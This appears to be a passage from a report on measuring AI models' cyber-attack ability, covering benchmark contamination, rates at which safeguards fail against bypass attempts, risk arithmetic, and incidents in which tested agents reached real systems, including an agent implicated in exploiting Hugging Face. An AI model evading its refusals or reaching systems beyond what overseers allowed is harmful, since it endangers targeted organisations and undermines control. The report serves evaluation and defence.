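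Tests can also become easier with age, as solutions spread and models train on them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two versions of ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software weaknesses. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version with weaknesses from the previous three months. The new weaknesses may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that a perfect score on old weaknesses can be a poor predictor of success on new ones.

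AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but most people can only use the protected versions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, down from 41% for Sol, even though Astra is more capable. A persistent attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. OpenAI also monitors accounts and limits suspicious ones more strictly, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

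Internet access has varied between tests. OpenAI explains that AISI deliberately left it on in some earlier range tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI turned it off for Zero Energy. An agent without internet access can't look up a recent weakness or download a tool, so its score probably underestimates what it could do for an attacker. Comparing a model tested with access to a later one tested without it could also hide some of the progress.

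Access can also differ by accident. Irregular meant to isolate some of its capture-the-flag tests, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. If this happened only in the guided runs of an experiment, an agent might find a solution online and the evaluator would wrongly credit its planner. The evaluator should record the connections from every run and check them before comparing results.

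### From test score to harm

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only one part of the risk. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a published method for estimating an organisation's cyber losses, breaks the risk into quantities that analysts can estimate separately:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the organisation and how likely they are to act. The chance of success depends on how the attackers' ability compares with the strength of the defences. The loss includes immediate costs, such as repairs, and later ones, such as fines and lost customers. Analysts normally enter a range for each quantity and simulate many possible years, which gives a range of losses instead of a single figure.

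The same approach can describe harm across many organisations if the number of attempts is expressed as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. Suppose 200 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $100,000 of damage. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Yearly damage |
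|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 200 | 50 | 1% | 100 | $10 million |
| Guidance raises success | 200 | 50 | 1.5% | 150 | $15 million |
| Guidance also halves the cost, and attackers try twice as often | 200 | 100 | 1.5% | 300 | $30 million |
| Ready-made guidance attracts new attackers | 300 | 100 | 1.5% | 450 | $45 million |

A matched comparison can measure the increase in success and the fall in cost per attempt. It can't show whether attackers would spend the savings on more attempts, since they might be short of time or targets rather than money. It also can't measure how many people would take up attacking, or how much damage attackers would do after getting in. In this example, the measured increase in success accounts for only $5 million of the $35 million rise.

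Cost affects the risk most directly when an agent already succeeds reliably. At the median costs on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 59 successful attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 23 with GPT-6 Astra. Real targets would not all be like Zero Energy, and stolen access is worth little to someone who can't use or sell it. But lower costs can lead to more attacks even when the success rate stays the same, so evaluators should report how guidance affects both cost and success rate.

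Guidance can also change who can carry out an attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap with other models. A risk estimate based on the original ranking would have counted only people with access to Mythos, but with the harness it must also include people who use cheaper models. A guidance experiment can reveal such a change if it includes weak models as well as the strongest one.

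The effect of guidance on the chance of success carries over to real networks only if the conditions missing from the test affect both agents equally. Suppose guidance raises success on a range from 40% to 60%. If a security team would have stopped half of the successful attacks, the rates become 20% and 30%, and the guided agent is still 1.5 times as successful. But suppose the guided agent follows a checklist that tells it to scan every machine first, which sets off more alarms. If the team stops 70% of the guided agent's successful attacks and 50% of the unguided agent's, the guided agent's rate falls to 18% and the unguided agent's to 20%, so guidance that helped on the range slightly hurts on the real network. Zennaro and Erdődi's simulated defender, which could detect a scan and move the vulnerable service, created the same kind of reversal.

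Multiplying uncertain estimates also makes the total very uncertain. If the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be nine times too high or too low. A good guidance experiment might halve the error in one factor, but that would barely narrow the range.

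Attacks also affect one another, which simple multiplication does not account for. One unknown weakness in popular software can open thousands of targets at once, so it may be hard to predict a bad year from an average one. Sperisen and colleagues, who saw one AI model build on an intrusion left by another, warn that partly repaired systems could become faster and cheaper to attack. But a wave of attacks also leads organisations to install updates, which makes later attacks less likely to succeed.

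### Do real intrusions arrive before the tests predict them?

In 2025, Anthropic reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the intrusion steps by itself. No model completed the cyber range The Last Ones until April 2026. Anyone who waited for a model to complete that range unaided before taking AI-run attacks seriously would have waited too long.

One reason is that the range required the agent to finish every stage alone, while a real attacker can step in when the agent gets stuck. Attackers can also choose among many targets and need only a few to be weak. The average number of stages completed would have been a better warning than the number of completed attacks, because it shows how much work is left for a person. An experiment that gave hints at the stages where the agent usually fails would be even closer to how a person and an agent work together.

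Some of the incidents in 2026 came from the testing itself. OpenAI's account of incidents involving its models includes the AISI and Irregular evaluations with internet access, and describes the steps taken to contain those incidents. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, but that Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This implies that a model below the threshold was involved. These cases are poor evidence of how often criminals succeed, because the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards, but they show that an agent can reach real systems before evaluators have agreed on how dangerous it is.

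The National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers relied on cheap models and ready-made frameworks, so a test of the most capable model would not have predicted the rise. To anticipate more attacks like these, evaluators could run a cheap model with and without one of those frameworks against ordinary, out-of-date systems and measure the cost of each success.
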